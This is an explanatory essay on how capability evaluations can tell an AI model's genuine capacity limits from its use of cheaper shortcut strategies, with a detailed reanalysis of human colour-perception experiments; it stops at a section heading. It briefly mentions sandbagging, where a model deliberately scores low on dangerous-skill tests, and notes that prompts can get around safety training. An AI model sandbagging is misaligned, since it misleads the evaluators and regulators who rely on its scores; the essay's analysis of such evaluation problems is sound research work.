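# Telling a Model's Capacity Limits from Its Use of Cheaper Strategies

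## What a failed test can mean

A capability evaluation is meant to test what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. Evaluators give the model a set of problems, score its answers, and infer from the score whether it has the ability. This inference is least reliable when the model fails. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, is shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible. Models often answer "2".

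Errors of this kind are systematic. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a counting test on 197 pairs of images. Each pair has a normal image and a version edited to change the correct count, and the question is the same for both. Qwen-3B, a small model, answered correctly on 138 of the normal images and 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 normal images, it repeated its answer after the edit. Rewording the question as an instruction to count hardly helped.

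These figures do not show whether the model can count legs, because a failure like this one has at least four possible explanations. The model may have hit a capacity limit, meaning that it lacks the information, computing steps or learned skill it needs, and no change of strategy would fix the failure. Or it may have used a cheaper strategy, also called a shortcut, which needs less computation than the full solution and succeeds in some or most cases. For example, a model can find the legs in the picture and count them, or it can recognise a peacock and recall that peacocks have two legs. Both methods give the same answer for an ordinary peacock, so a high score on ordinary pictures does not show which one the model used.

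The fault may also lie in the test. The third leg might be hard to make out against the tail, the answer key might be wrong, or the scoring program might reject a correct answer because of its form. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite an example of the last problem, in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two versions. Only the layout of its code had changed, and the scoring could not handle the new layout. The remaining possibility is sandbagging, where a model scores low on purpose because of what people will do with the score. There is little reason to suspect this in a question about a peacock, but more reason to suspect it in a test of dangerous skills.

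Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, as Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), and the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can help someone produce a pathogen. If the model lacks the skill, the result holds for anyone who uses it without modifying it. If the model has the skill but didn't use it, the result holds only for the prompt, token budget and settings the evaluator chose. Other users can choose different ones, so a regulator who treats this failure as proof that the skill is missing has learned very little about the danger.

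### Where a capacity limit can lie

"It can't" is itself ambiguous, since a limit can lie at three different levels.

A model can fail a test because it never receives the information the task requires. Language models process text as chunks, or tokens, produced by a program called a tokenizer. The word "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so a model asked to count its letters has no direct view of them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on arguments against ascribing mental states to language models, compares failure at this task to a limit of perception and warns against drawing strong conclusions from it about the model's cognitive abilities.

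A failure at the level of computation means that the information arrives but the architecture cannot do the work in the steps allowed. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, which limits the serial work it can do before it writes the next token. Longer calculations have to continue in reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before answering. *LLM Complexity* (2026) sets out a way to measure how much the number of reasoning tokens matters. The experimenters have the model write one reasoning trace of 16,000 tokens for each problem, cut the trace at shorter lengths from 1,000 tokens upwards, and make the model answer from what is left. Since every cut comes from the same trace, a difference in accuracy reflects the additional computation rather than chance variation between samples. Accuracy is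 then a function of the kind of problem, its size and the token budget, so a claim that a model "cannot solve" a problem is incomplete unless it states the budget.

A failure at the level of skill means that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never came to encode a way of doing the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a statistical criterion for this. If none of 128 sampled answers to the same problem is correct, the true success rate is below about 3/128, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence, because at that rate 128 straight failures would occur about one time in twenty. The paper treats such problems as having effectively no chance of success under the current weights.

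*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) draws the line more generously. There a problem counts as within a model's reach if a single attempt succeeds with a probability above a small threshold, typically somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who draws 128 answers will see no successes about 88% of the time. A problem can therefore be within the model's reach by one criterion and beyond it by the other. More seriously, neither criterion identifies why the model fails. A model that recalls "two" for every peacock will give 128 wrong answers whether or not it can count. Drawing more samples helps if the model sometimes counts, but may not help if it never does.

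The claim that a model can't do something may be true at one level and false at another. Putting hyphens between the letters of "strawberry" usually makes the tokenizer split the word into separate letters, which gives the model the missing information without changing its weights. Harding and Sharadin report a real case in which a change of tokenization considerably improved language models' scores on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles about patterns. A model may also receive every letter and still have no reliable way of counting them.

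When a task has several steps, the limit may also lie in an earlier step than the one the test is named after. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, distinguishes two scores for the same step. "Natural capability" is the model's success rate when it must do every step itself, and "intrinsic capability" is its success rate when the experimenter supplies correct results for the earlier steps. In the peacock test, the experimenter would give the model the position of each leg and ask for the total. If its total is now three, the model can count, and it failed before because it couldn't find the legs or didn't look for them.

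### Competence, performance and "trying"

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In bad light or when distracted, Kevin will make mistakes, but he still has the ability. Success can also mislead. Kevin might sort a batch perfectly because he has seen those vases before with their labels on, or because the forgeries in it happen to be unusually poor. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, makes the same point about language models. They can succeed or fail for the wrong reasons, so later findings may overturn the evidence from either result.

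Research on grammar shows how far a model's test results can fall short of its knowledge. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) recounts that Dentella and colleagues asked models outright whether sentences were grammatical and got answers close to chance, with a bias towards "yes". Hu and Levy objected that answering such a question requires the ability to follow instructions as well as knowledge of grammar. Another method checks whether a model assigns the higher probability to a grammatical sentence or to a minimally altered ungrammatical one. By this measure, the models agreed with human judgements much more closely. Song and colleagues later ran both methods on the same pairs of sentences and found that models trained for chat retained grammatical knowledge that they failed to express in conversation.

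Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners count a model as able to do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the tokenizer and the method of sampling answers. This definition deals with Kevin's bad lighting but not with the shabby forgeries, which have a counterpart in machine learning. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed that three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises, could account for most of the score. When they wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

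So Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model "tries" to add two numbers, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding them rather than, say, at repeating a number from the prompt. The quotation marks are theirs, and Harding and Sharadin do not mean that the model has a will.

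One proposed behavioural test has two parts. The output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant. If a model answers "57" to 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rephrasing the question as a request for "the sum" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question is will fail the first part. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and judges the ability on the rest.

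For the peacock, the number of legs matters to the task. In the test of Qwen-3B, the answer stayed the same in 131 of the 138 cases where the correct count changed. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, the model was not trying to count in those 131 cases, so they are not evidence of how well it counts when it tries. At most seven cases remain, too few to support any conclusion. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems.

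The definition also separates interventions that affect whether a model tries the intended task from those that affect how likely it is to succeed when it tries. On this view, worked examples in the prompt get the model to try the task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success given that it tries. Safety training mostly affects whether the model tries, so a model that refuses to write hate speech has usually not lost the ability to write it. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of further training that rewards the answers people prefer, leaves most harmful abilities in place. It changes the network little compared with earlier training, a modest amount of additional training undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it.

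The definition's behavioural test can mistake a complete lack of ability for not trying. A model that receives no information about the third leg will also give the same answer before and after the edit. The test would class it as not trying, and the evaluator would throw away the runs that reveal the limit. The definition also has trouble with a model whose safety training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it can no longer produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and suggest requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result.

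Another difficulty is that a shortcut counts against an ability only if it fails in some cases, so somebody has to decide which cases belong to the task. If judging vases by their condition gave the right answer for every vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin would grant that Kevin can detect forgeries. They would also allow that a system that never meets an unusual case has the ability within that setting. Models are also harder to interpret than human subjects, because an experimenter can assume a good deal about what a person is trying to do and has less to go on with a model. Since behaviour alone is always compatible with more than one explanation, Harding and Sharadin expect that some cases will require a look at the model's internal workings.

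In their account, the model is the network alone, and the tokenizer is part of the background. This convention also affects the three levels of capacity. Under it, a missing skill is a limit of the model, but a small token budget is not, and neither is the fact that the tokenizer hides the letters in "strawberry". Someone who buys a finished product with a fixed tokenizer and token budget may reasonably draw the model's boundary elsewhere.

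### Why a capable system would take a shortcut

Knowing that a model did something other than the intended task doesn't explain why it did so. The theory of resource rationality offers a possible reason, which is that the full solution was not worth the computation it required. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding must suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. He described people as "satisficing", or taking the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, this person may take it without looking at the remaining five.

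Researchers in artificial intelligence later gave the idea a stricter form, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to the human mind. In their account the best strategy is the one that maximises the expected reward minus the expected cost of the computation. In a simplified notation,

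$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\mid h\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(h)\big]\Big).$$

Here *H* is the set of strategies the system can carry out, and *u* is the value of the result. The cost covers the time and mental resources the strategy uses, measured by the value they could have produced elsewhere. The averages are over the situations the system meets in its environment.

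The formula exactly distinguishes two of the four explanations. A capacity limit means that *H* does not contain the strategy that would give the right answer. If the model is using a cheaper strategy instead, *H* does contain the right one, but it loses the comparison. Suppose one animal picture in a hundred shows an unusual number of legs, and counting always gives the right answer. Recall then gets 99 out of 100 right, so counting earns one more correct answer per hundred pictures. Counting wins the comparison only if that one answer is worth more than the effort of counting a hundred times.

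The effort that thinking takes can also change what kind of strategy is best. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) describes an analysis by Vul and colleagues of a decision-maker who imagines possible outcomes one at a time, each with some effort. When the effort is small, the best policy is to imagine many outcomes and pick the action with the highest expected value. As the effort grows, the best policy shifts towards acting on a single imagined outcome. The decision-maker then starts to choose each option about as often as it succeeds, which looks like an error to an observer.

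The effort a strategy saves doesn't always justify the errors it causes. An analyst who can freely choose how heavily to weigh effort could excuse almost any mistake as a way of saving it. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present the approach as a method for generating precise hypotheses that researchers can then reject by experiment.

### A choice made on the spot or fixed in training

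The formula doesn't specify what does the maximising or when. The system might do it afresh on each task. Before thinking further, it would estimate what *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) and the earlier literature call the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the resources deliberation uses. Lieder and Griffiths mostly hold that evolution, development and learning solve the problem in advance, and that people facing a decision apply a ready-made rule without working through the trade-off. Such a rule depends on the experience that shaped it, so in a new environment it can keep producing answers that suited the old one.

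For an AI model, the corresponding process is training. A model trained on many examples of two-legged birds may have learned to answer from the species, and it will then do so for the three-legged peacock without comparing how much computation each strategy takes. A pass through the network takes the same amount of arithmetic whichever strategy the model uses, so a shortcut saves computation during answering only if the model also writes fewer reasoning tokens. The shortcut may also save network capacity and training that the model could use for other things.

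The available evidence tends to support habits fixed in training as the explanation. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six reasoning tasks at low, medium and high settings of "reasoning effort". The number of reasoning tokens hardly changed between settings on arithmetic, and changed only modestly on the other tasks. At every setting, the models wrote more for harder problems, and this held in 47 of 48 comparisons overall. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as a ceiling and that the models learned during training how to spread their effort. A learned habit can therefore include doing more work on problems that look hard. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from one family of models, the statistical tests were inconclusive, and a setting that barely alters the amount of reasoning is a weak test of whether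 a model can adjust it.

*R³-Bench* (2026) gives models several problems that draw on one shared budget, so effort spent on one leaves less for the others. Five of the six leading models compared could solve more than half of the problems, but only one scored above 50% on the benchmark's measure of resource-rational changes of strategy. Skill at solving single problems evidently does not ensure skill at deciding how much effort to spend on each.

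If the model chooses its strategy on each task by weighing accuracy against computation, a higher reward for accuracy or a larger budget should bring out the full solution. If training fixed the choice, the model may keep answering "two" regardless of the reward or budget, and its failure will look just like a capacity limit even though it can count. The evaluator then has to change the problem so that the habit no longer applies, look for the missing information inside the network, or train the model further.

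## How the question was tested on human perception

The same problem has come up in research on human vision, where two teams gave people nearly the same task and disagreed about why their answers fell short. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, concluded that people lose most of the visual information before they decide, probably because the brain's decision-making circuits lack the capacity to hold it. Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, argued that people may drop the information because the task gives them little reason to keep it.

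In Yeon and Rahnev's first experiment, 32 people looked at a square of 49 coloured circles for half a second. One colour filled 16 of the circles and three others filled 11 each. The viewer then had to name the most frequent colour. In some blocks of trials, the viewer chose among all four colours. In others, the viewer chose between the most frequent colour and one other, and didn't learn which two colours were the options until the circles had gone.

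Suppose white was the most common colour, but a viewer thinks it was blue and must then choose between white and green. A viewer who still has some sense of how common every colour was can compare the two, while one who remembers only "blue" has to guess.

### Three models of what a viewer keeps

Yeon and Rahnev turned these possibilities into formal models of the viewer. Each model starts from the same sensory stage, in which every colour produces a noisy amount of evidence that it is the dominant one. The models differ in how much of this evidence reaches the decision. In the population model, all of it does, and the viewer picks whichever colour on offer has the most evidence. In the two-highest model, only the evidence for the two colours with the most evidence reaches the decision. In the summary model, only the evidence for the top colour does. If no evidence about either colour on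 offer reaches the decision, the viewer guesses.

Four-option trials can't separate these models, because under every model the viewer picks the strongest colour. Yeon and Rahnev therefore used those trials to estimate how clearly each person saw the colours, then calculated what each model predicted for the two-option trials, with nothing left to adjust. People were right on 69.2% of the four-option trials and 78% of the two-option trials. For the two-option trials, the population model had predicted 84.2% and the summary model 79.7%.

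They also compared the models by the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a measure of misfit, so lower is better. None of the models had adjustable parameters at this stage, so the AIC was −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed answers. If two models differ by Δ points, the better one makes the data $e^{\Delta/2}$ times as probable. Researchers often treat a difference of 3 points as suggestive and 10 as strong. The summary model beat the population model by 24.3 points for the average viewer, which means it made the data about 190,000 times as probable, and it fitted better for 30 of the 32 viewers. It also beat the two-highest model.

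The finding held with different materials. Ten people did 3,000 trials each with six symbols in place of the four colours, and scored 71.6% when they had two options. The summary model predicted 70.1% and the population model 77.5%. With three groups of dots moving in different directions, the summary model's lead shrank to 5.5 points.

A good fit for the summary model describes what information people used, but doesn't establish that they couldn't have used more. To argue that they couldn't, Yeon and Rahnev reasoned about the brain. Decision-making circuits have to deal with colour, shape, orientation and much else, so they may have no room for the detail that specialised sensory areas hold. The information may also fade on the way. Yeon and Rahnev said this was the likely cause, but that their study didn't address the cause directly.

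Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed hundreds of findings in which people fell short of the mathematically best decision. Their list of proposed causes includes limited capacity, information that people ignore, and an "inability to employ a complex decision rule". They describe this last cause as people adopting a simpler rule when the best one is complex, which could be a limit or a choice. They accepted that an apparent error might be the best option once time, boredom and energy are taken into account, but thought that nobody could yet quantify these factors. They considered such an explanation a "just-so story" until further experiments test it.

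Lee and colleagues set out to provide such a test. They pointed out that in Yeon and Rahnev's task the right answer was always the dominant colour. A viewer could therefore attend to whichever colour looked most common and barely register the others, or take in all four and then let three fade from memory. Either way, the answers would fit the summary model, even if the viewer could have kept all four colours in mind if the task had required it.

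### What the simple strategy costs

Whether it makes sense to ignore three colours depends on how many correct answers the viewer loses by doing so. In a two-option trial, the viewer chooses between the dominant colour and one of the others, picked at random. Let $P_i$ be the probability that the dominant colour ranks $i$-th in the viewer's evidence.

If the dominant colour ranks first, the viewer is right under every model. If it ranks second, a population viewer is wrong only when the alternative is the one colour ranked above it, which happens one time in three. If it ranks third, two of the three possible alternatives rank above it, so the viewer is right one time in three. If it ranks last, the viewer is always wrong.

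A summary viewer has only the top-ranked colour to go on. When that isn't the dominant colour, there is one chance in three that it is the alternative on offer, in which case the viewer picks it and is wrong. Otherwise the viewer guesses and is right half the time. The chance of success is then 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, whether the dominant colour ranks second, third or last. So

$$A_{\text{pop}}=P_1+\tfrac{2}{3}P_2+\tfrac{1}{3}P_3,\qquad A_{\text{sum}}=P_1+\tfrac{1}{3}(P_2+P_3+P_4),$$

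and the difference between them is $\tfrac{1}{3}(P_2-P_4)$.

Yeon and Rahnev had derived this difference without putting numbers to it. Lee and colleagues did so by assuming that a colour's chance of ranking first equals its share of the circles. The remaining colours then compete for the next rank in proportion to their own counts, and so on. With 16 circles of the dominant colour and 11 of each of the others,

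$$\begin{aligned}
P_1&=\tfrac{16}{49}=0.327\\
P_2&=\tfrac{33}{49}\cdot\tfrac{16}{38}=0.284\\
P_3&=\tfrac{33}{49}\cdot\tfrac{22}{38}\cdot\tfrac{16}{27}=0.231\\
P_4&=\tfrac{33}{49}\cdot\tfrac{22}{38}\cdot\tfrac{11}{27}=0.159.
\end{aligned}$$

The population viewer's accuracy is 0.327 + 0.189 + 0.077 = 0.593, and the summary viewer's is 0.327 + 0.224 = 0.551. Forgetting three of the four colours lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

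The assumption behind these numbers is crude, since it implies that people pick the dominant colour out of four only 33% of the time, and Yeon and Rahnev's viewers managed 69%. The gap between the models is more trustworthy than the accuracies, because the predictions fitted to real viewers, 84.2% and 79.7%, are also only 4.5 points apart. The simple strategy loses no accuracy on four-option trials. If keeping track of the other colours takes noticeable effort over hundreds of trials, a resource-rational viewer could well decide not to track them. The gap of only four or five points also makes it hard for the experimenter to tell the models apart.

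One of Yeon and Rahnev's experiments looks harder to explain in this way because the discarded information would have helped with second tries, but the incentive to keep it was even weaker than in the colour task. Viewers chose from all six symbols on every trial and got a second try after 40% of wrong answers. A viewer who still had the full evidence should have got 40.9% of the second tries right, but people got 29.6%. People's first answers were right about half the time, so second tries came up on only about one trial in five. Scoring 11 percentage points higher on those trials would have raised the overall score by roughly 2 points.

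To make forgetting reduce accuracy more, Lee and colleagues went through the possible ways of dividing 49 circles among four colours. Counts of 33, 12, 3 and 1 gave the widest gap between the population and summary models, 25 points. They rejected that split because the dominant colour would have been so obvious that nearly everyone would get nearly everything right, and chose 20, 17, 9 and 3 instead. With these counts, the dominant colour ranks first, second, third or last with probabilities 0.408, 0.335, 0.205 and 0.052. The predicted accuracies are 0.700 for the population model and 0.605 for the summary model, so the predicted loss from using the simple strategy rises to 9.5 points.

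### Making the other colours count

Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 30 students in each. They mixed the trial types at random, so that students looking at the circles could not tell which question would follow. They also told students to choose the *more* common of the colours offered, which might not be the dominant one.

The first experiment kept the counts at 16, 11, 11 and 11. Each person did a standard phase and an adjusted phase, and half the group did the adjusted phase first. In the standard phase, a third of the trials offered four colours and the rest offered the dominant colour with one other, much as in the original study. The adjusted phase replaced half of those two-option trials with pairs that excluded the dominant colour. On these pairs, someone who had noticed only the dominant colour would have no basis for choosing between the two options.

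The second experiment repeated both phases with counts of 20, 17, 9 and 3. The third used 23, 19, 6 and 1, dropped the standard phase, and never offered the dominant colour on a two-option trial. The options on two thirds of those trials were the two rarest colours.

In every experiment, Lee and colleagues estimated the sensory stage from the four-option trials alone. In the simplest case, the evidence for the dominant colour varies around a mean μ and the evidence for each of the others varies around zero, all with a standard deviation of 1. For each person and phase, they estimated the value of μ at which the dominant colour has the strongest evidence as often as that person chose it. If they had estimated μ from the two-option trials, its value would have depended on which decision model they were testing, and they would have judged each model using a value derived from that model's own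 assumptions.

The table shows each model's average AIC in Lee and colleagues' experiments relative to the best model in its row, which is set to 0.

| Experiment and phase | Two-option trials compared | Summary | Two-highest | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, standard | dominant colour offered | 0 | 0.85 | 2.15 |
| 1, adjusted | dominant colour offered | 0 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| 2, standard | dominant colour offered | 7.97 | 0 | 5.17 |
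| 2, adjusted | dominant colour offered | 7.63 | 0 | 2.49 |
| 2, adjusted | dominant colour left out | 17.88 | 0 | 10.30 |
| 3 | dominant colour left out | 72.83 | 27.60 | 0 |

The best model shifts from the simplest to the most complex as the task becomes more demanding. Lee and colleagues conclude that people form complex representations when they need them and simple ones otherwise, and that the earlier results may reflect strategy rather than a lack of capacity.

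### Demands or stimulus?

The top two rows of the table support this less than they seem to. The standard phase was close to a repeat of the original experiment, but the summary model led the population model by only 2.15 points, compared with 24.3 in Yeon and Rahnev's study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yeon and Rahnev fitted the full pattern of colour choices and Lee and colleagues fitted only whether each answer was right. Lee and colleagues also used an array about four times as wide in the visual field, and they mixed the trial types, which Yeon and Rahnev had kept in separate blocks. Whatever the reason for the smaller lead, the strong preference for the summary model was missing before the demands changed, so the change had little preference left to remove.

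The AIC difference fell from 2.15 to 1.05 in the adjusted phase, which had half as many of the trials used in this comparison. AIC differences add up over trials, so halving the trials would reduce 2.15 to about 1.08 even if people looked at the circles in the same way. Lee and colleagues read the drop as a sign that the new trials had weakened the evidence for the simple model. Those trials also had no right answer, because the three lesser colours each filled 11 circles. People didn't know this, but attending to those colours couldn't have improved their score.

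The two phases of the second experiment make a much better comparison, because the same people saw the same kind of display in both and only the questions changed. The two-highest model's lead over the population model fell from 5.17 to 2.49, again about what halving the number of trials would produce. Its lead over the summary model should also have halved, to about 4 points, but it stayed at 7.63, so the evidence against the summary model nearly doubled per trial. The added demand seems to have moved people further from keeping a single colour on the trials common to both phases, without moving them measurably closer to keeping all four.

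The order of the phases had a large effect. On adjusted-phase trials that left out the dominant colour, the two-highest model fitted the data better than the population model by 18.26 points for people who had begun with the standard phase, and by 1.21 for those who had begun with the adjusted phase. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first group formed a habit of watching the top colours while that was enough, and kept it after the task changed. This is probably the best evidence in the study that people's experience of a task's demands shapes what they retain.

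This evidence can't be conclusive, though. Each order had only about 15 people, so a few unusual viewers could shift an average a good deal. Those who began with the adjusted phase also showed stronger evidence against the summary model in both phases, perhaps because they carried over a broader way of looking or just happened to see the colours better. And in the first experiment the order effect went the other way. In the standard phase, the summary model fitted better than the population model by 3.52 points for people who had already done the adjusted phase, against about 0.6 for those who started with the standard phase.

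The third experiment gives the clearest result, but its comparison is the least controlled because it changed the colour counts, the mix of questions and the session length all at once and had no low-demand phase. It also made the models easier to tell apart. The next table applies the ranking formula to all three models. The population and summary figures in its first three rows come from Lee and colleagues, and the rest follow from the same formula.

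| Colour counts | Two-option trials | Population | Two-highest | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 11, 11, 11 | dominant colour offered | 59.3% | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| 20, 17, 9, 3 | dominant colour offered | 70.0% | 67.4% | 60.5% |
| 20, 17, 9, 3 | dominant colour left out | 75.1% | 68.4% | 59.5% |
| 23, 19, 6, 1 | mix used in Experiment 3 | 85.6% | 69.0% | 58.7% |

The population model's lead over the two-highest model grows from about 1 point in the top row to almost 17 in the bottom one. A wider gap between the models' predictions inflates the winning margin, but it can't by itself make a wrong model win. If people in the third experiment had kept only two colours, the two-highest model should have won by more than before. An AIC difference grows roughly with the square of the gap in predicted accuracy. On trials that leave out the dominant colour, that gap is 2.5 times as wide in the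 third experiment as in the second, so the same behaviour would produce an AIC difference about six times as large. Dividing the population model's winning margin of 27.6 by six gives between 4 and 5 points, and adjusting for the greater number of such trials in the third experiment lowers it further. That is still some way from the result in the second experiment among people who began with the adjusted phase, where the population model lost by 1.21 points. Behaviour therefore seems to have changed, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

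The stimulus may have caused part of that change. The four colours filled 23, 19, 6 and 1 circles, and a viewer may notice the difference between six green circles and one red one with almost no effort. In resource-rational terms, the experiment raised the reward for keeping the information but may also have reduced the effort required. Lee and colleagues never measured that effort, so their results can't show which change mattered, or whether people balanced reward and effort as well as possible. The experiments test only whether the behaviour was what Rahnev and Denison call "sensible", meaning suited to a person's goals and constraints, and not whether it was as good as it could be.

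### How far the simple strategies still worked

Lee and colleagues designed the third experiment so that keeping fewer than all four colours would give accuracy at or below chance, apart from a few combinations that they thought nobody would sustain. With the colours numbered from 1 (most common) to 4 (rarest), every eight trials include one that offers colours 2 and 3, one that offers 2 and 4, four that offer 3 and 4, and two that offer all four. By their count, someone who keeps colours 1 and 2 gets half of these right, namely the two four-option trials and the two pairs that include colour 2.

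This count scores the four trials with colours 3 and 4 as wrong. A viewer who knows nothing about either colour would guess, as in Lee and colleagues' two-highest model, and get about two of the four right, for a total of six out of eight, or 75%. Keeping only the dominant colour gives 62.5% by the same reasoning, and guessing on every trial gives about 44%. The simple strategies lose much more here than the 4 points they lost at the start, so the demand did go up. But they still score well above chance, and a viewer content with 75% could have kept to two colours.

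Elimination does even better. Suppose a viewer notices only the most common colour and the rarest one. Lee and colleagues credit this strategy with 25% because they count only the four-option trials. But a viewer who knows that red was the rarest can rule it out whenever it appears, which settles all five pairs that include colour 4. With the two four-option trials and a guess between colours 2 and 3, the expected score is 7.5 out of eight, or 94%. Both calculations leave out perceptual noise, as the original one does. Spotting a colour that fills a single circle doesn't seem implausible, but Lee and colleagues didn't fit a model of this strategy. They could check for it by looking separately at the pairs of colours 2 and 3, where a viewer using elimination would have to guess even though one colour fills 19 circles and the other fills 6.

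With four colours, the population model makes exactly the same predictions as a three-highest model, in which the viewer keeps only the three strongest colours. Such a viewer always knows about at least one of any two colours on offer and can treat the missing colour as the weakest. The third experiment therefore supports the view that people can keep more than the top two colours. It doesn't show whether they keep a full distribution or whether a limit appears with six symbols, which Yeon and Rahnev also tested.

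The fitting also has a weakness. Because the counts were unequal, Lee and colleagues had to estimate three means for each person instead of one. In the second experiment, they checked the estimates by testing whether they reproduced the person's accuracy on four-option trials. Many combinations of three means would match that single number. This matters because the population model's predictions when the dominant colour is missing depend on the means of the rarer colours.

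### The experiment that would settle it

The missing comparison would keep the display the same and change only the task demands. Everyone would see 23, 19, 6 and 1 circles for the same number of trials. One group would get questions that always include the dominant colour, and the other would get the mix from the third experiment. The groups would need different people, because the second experiment suggests that habits carry over. Both groups would then get the same short, unannounced block of questions about the non-dominant colours, and the experimenters would compare the models on that block alone.

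If the low-demand group fitted a simpler model than the other group, the difference would be due to the demands. If both groups fitted the population model, people were probably keeping the information all along because this display makes it so easy. People who get several surprise questions in a row will start to prepare for them, so only the first few would be fully informative, and the experiment would need many participants with a few trials each. Repeating it with 20, 17, 9 and 3 circles would show how much the display contributes.

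### What an evaluator can take over

Calculating how much forgetting would lower scores required no participants, and an evaluator can do the same kind of calculation before running a model. When one animal picture in a hundred shows an unusual number of legs, recalling the usual number scores only one point less than counting perfectly, and ordinary counting mistakes could easily hide that difference. The calculation should include guessing and elimination, especially on multiple-choice tests, because leaving them out made the two-highest strategy look 25 points worse than it was.

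Both teams also used trials where the competing explanations agreed to set the uncertain quantities, then predicted the trials where they differed. An evaluator who instead adjusts each explanation to the disputed items can make almost any explanation fit. When two conditions are compared, the scored items should be the same in kind and number. Otherwise, a difference like the one between 2.15 and 1.05 can come from how the items were counted alone.

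Order effects are easier to control in a language model than in a person. The evaluator can run each condition in a new session with the same weights, so one condition can't affect the next, but a habit from training will still be present in every session.

However, changing the mix of questions may not work on a model as it did on people. Lee and colleagues' participants saw hundreds of trials in a row and could notice that the dominant colour was often missing from the options. A model that answers each question in a separate session has no information about the other questions. Raising the share of unusual pictures from one in a hundred to one in two will change its average score without changing how it approaches any single picture. To give the model the participants' experience, the evaluator has to put earlier examples in the prompt or train the model on the new mix.

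## What each explanation predicts

To distinguish between the explanations for a failed run, an evaluator must change at least one of the task, the value of a right answer, the computation allowed or the model itself. Some of these changes separate the explanations well, while others hardly help.

Imagine a system with two ways of answering a kind of question. Its cheap strategy gets 80% of answers right and costs 1 unit of computation. The full computation gets 95% right and costs 5 units. Let R be the value of a right answer and λ the price of a unit of computation, in the same currency. An answer is then worth 0.80R − λ on average with the cheap strategy and 0.95R − 5λ with the full computation. The full computation is the better choice when

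$$0.95R-5\lambda>0.80R-\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad R>\frac{4\lambda}{0.15}\approx 26.7\lambda.$$

If a right answer is worth less than that, a resource-rational system settles for 80% even though it could reach 95%.

The evaluator then builds a task variant on which the shortcut is right only half the time, while the full computation is still right 95% of the time. The full computation's advantage grows from 15 to 45 percentage points, so it is worth using once R exceeds about 8.9λ. In a test with equal numbers of ordinary and variant items, the shortcut averages 65%. If the system can't tell the items apart before choosing a strategy, the full computation is worth using only once R exceeds about 13.3λ. The table shows the resulting scores.

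| Value of a right answer | Ordinary items | Half-and-half mix | Variant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5λ | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 10λ | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| 20λ | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 30λ | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Any value, if the system can't do the full computation | 80% | 65% | 50% |

At 20λ, the score rises from 80% to 95% when the shortcut stops working, because it is no longer worth using. A capacity limit can't produce that pattern. At 5λ, however, the system that could do better gets the same scores as the one that couldn't. A fall in the score on variant items therefore shows that the system relied on the shortcut, but not that it had no other method.

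If a system can identify the variant items with little computation, then at any value between 8.9λ and 26.7λ it will use the shortcut on ordinary items and the full computation on the variants. It will therefore do better on the variants, even though they were meant to be harder.

These predictions assume that the system chooses a strategy on each task. If training fixed the choice, it depended on the values in force during training. A model trained on ordinary items at 20λ would have learned the shortcut and would keep scoring 50% on the variant whatever the value of R at test time, so its scores would always match the bottom row of the table.

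### When more computation stops helping

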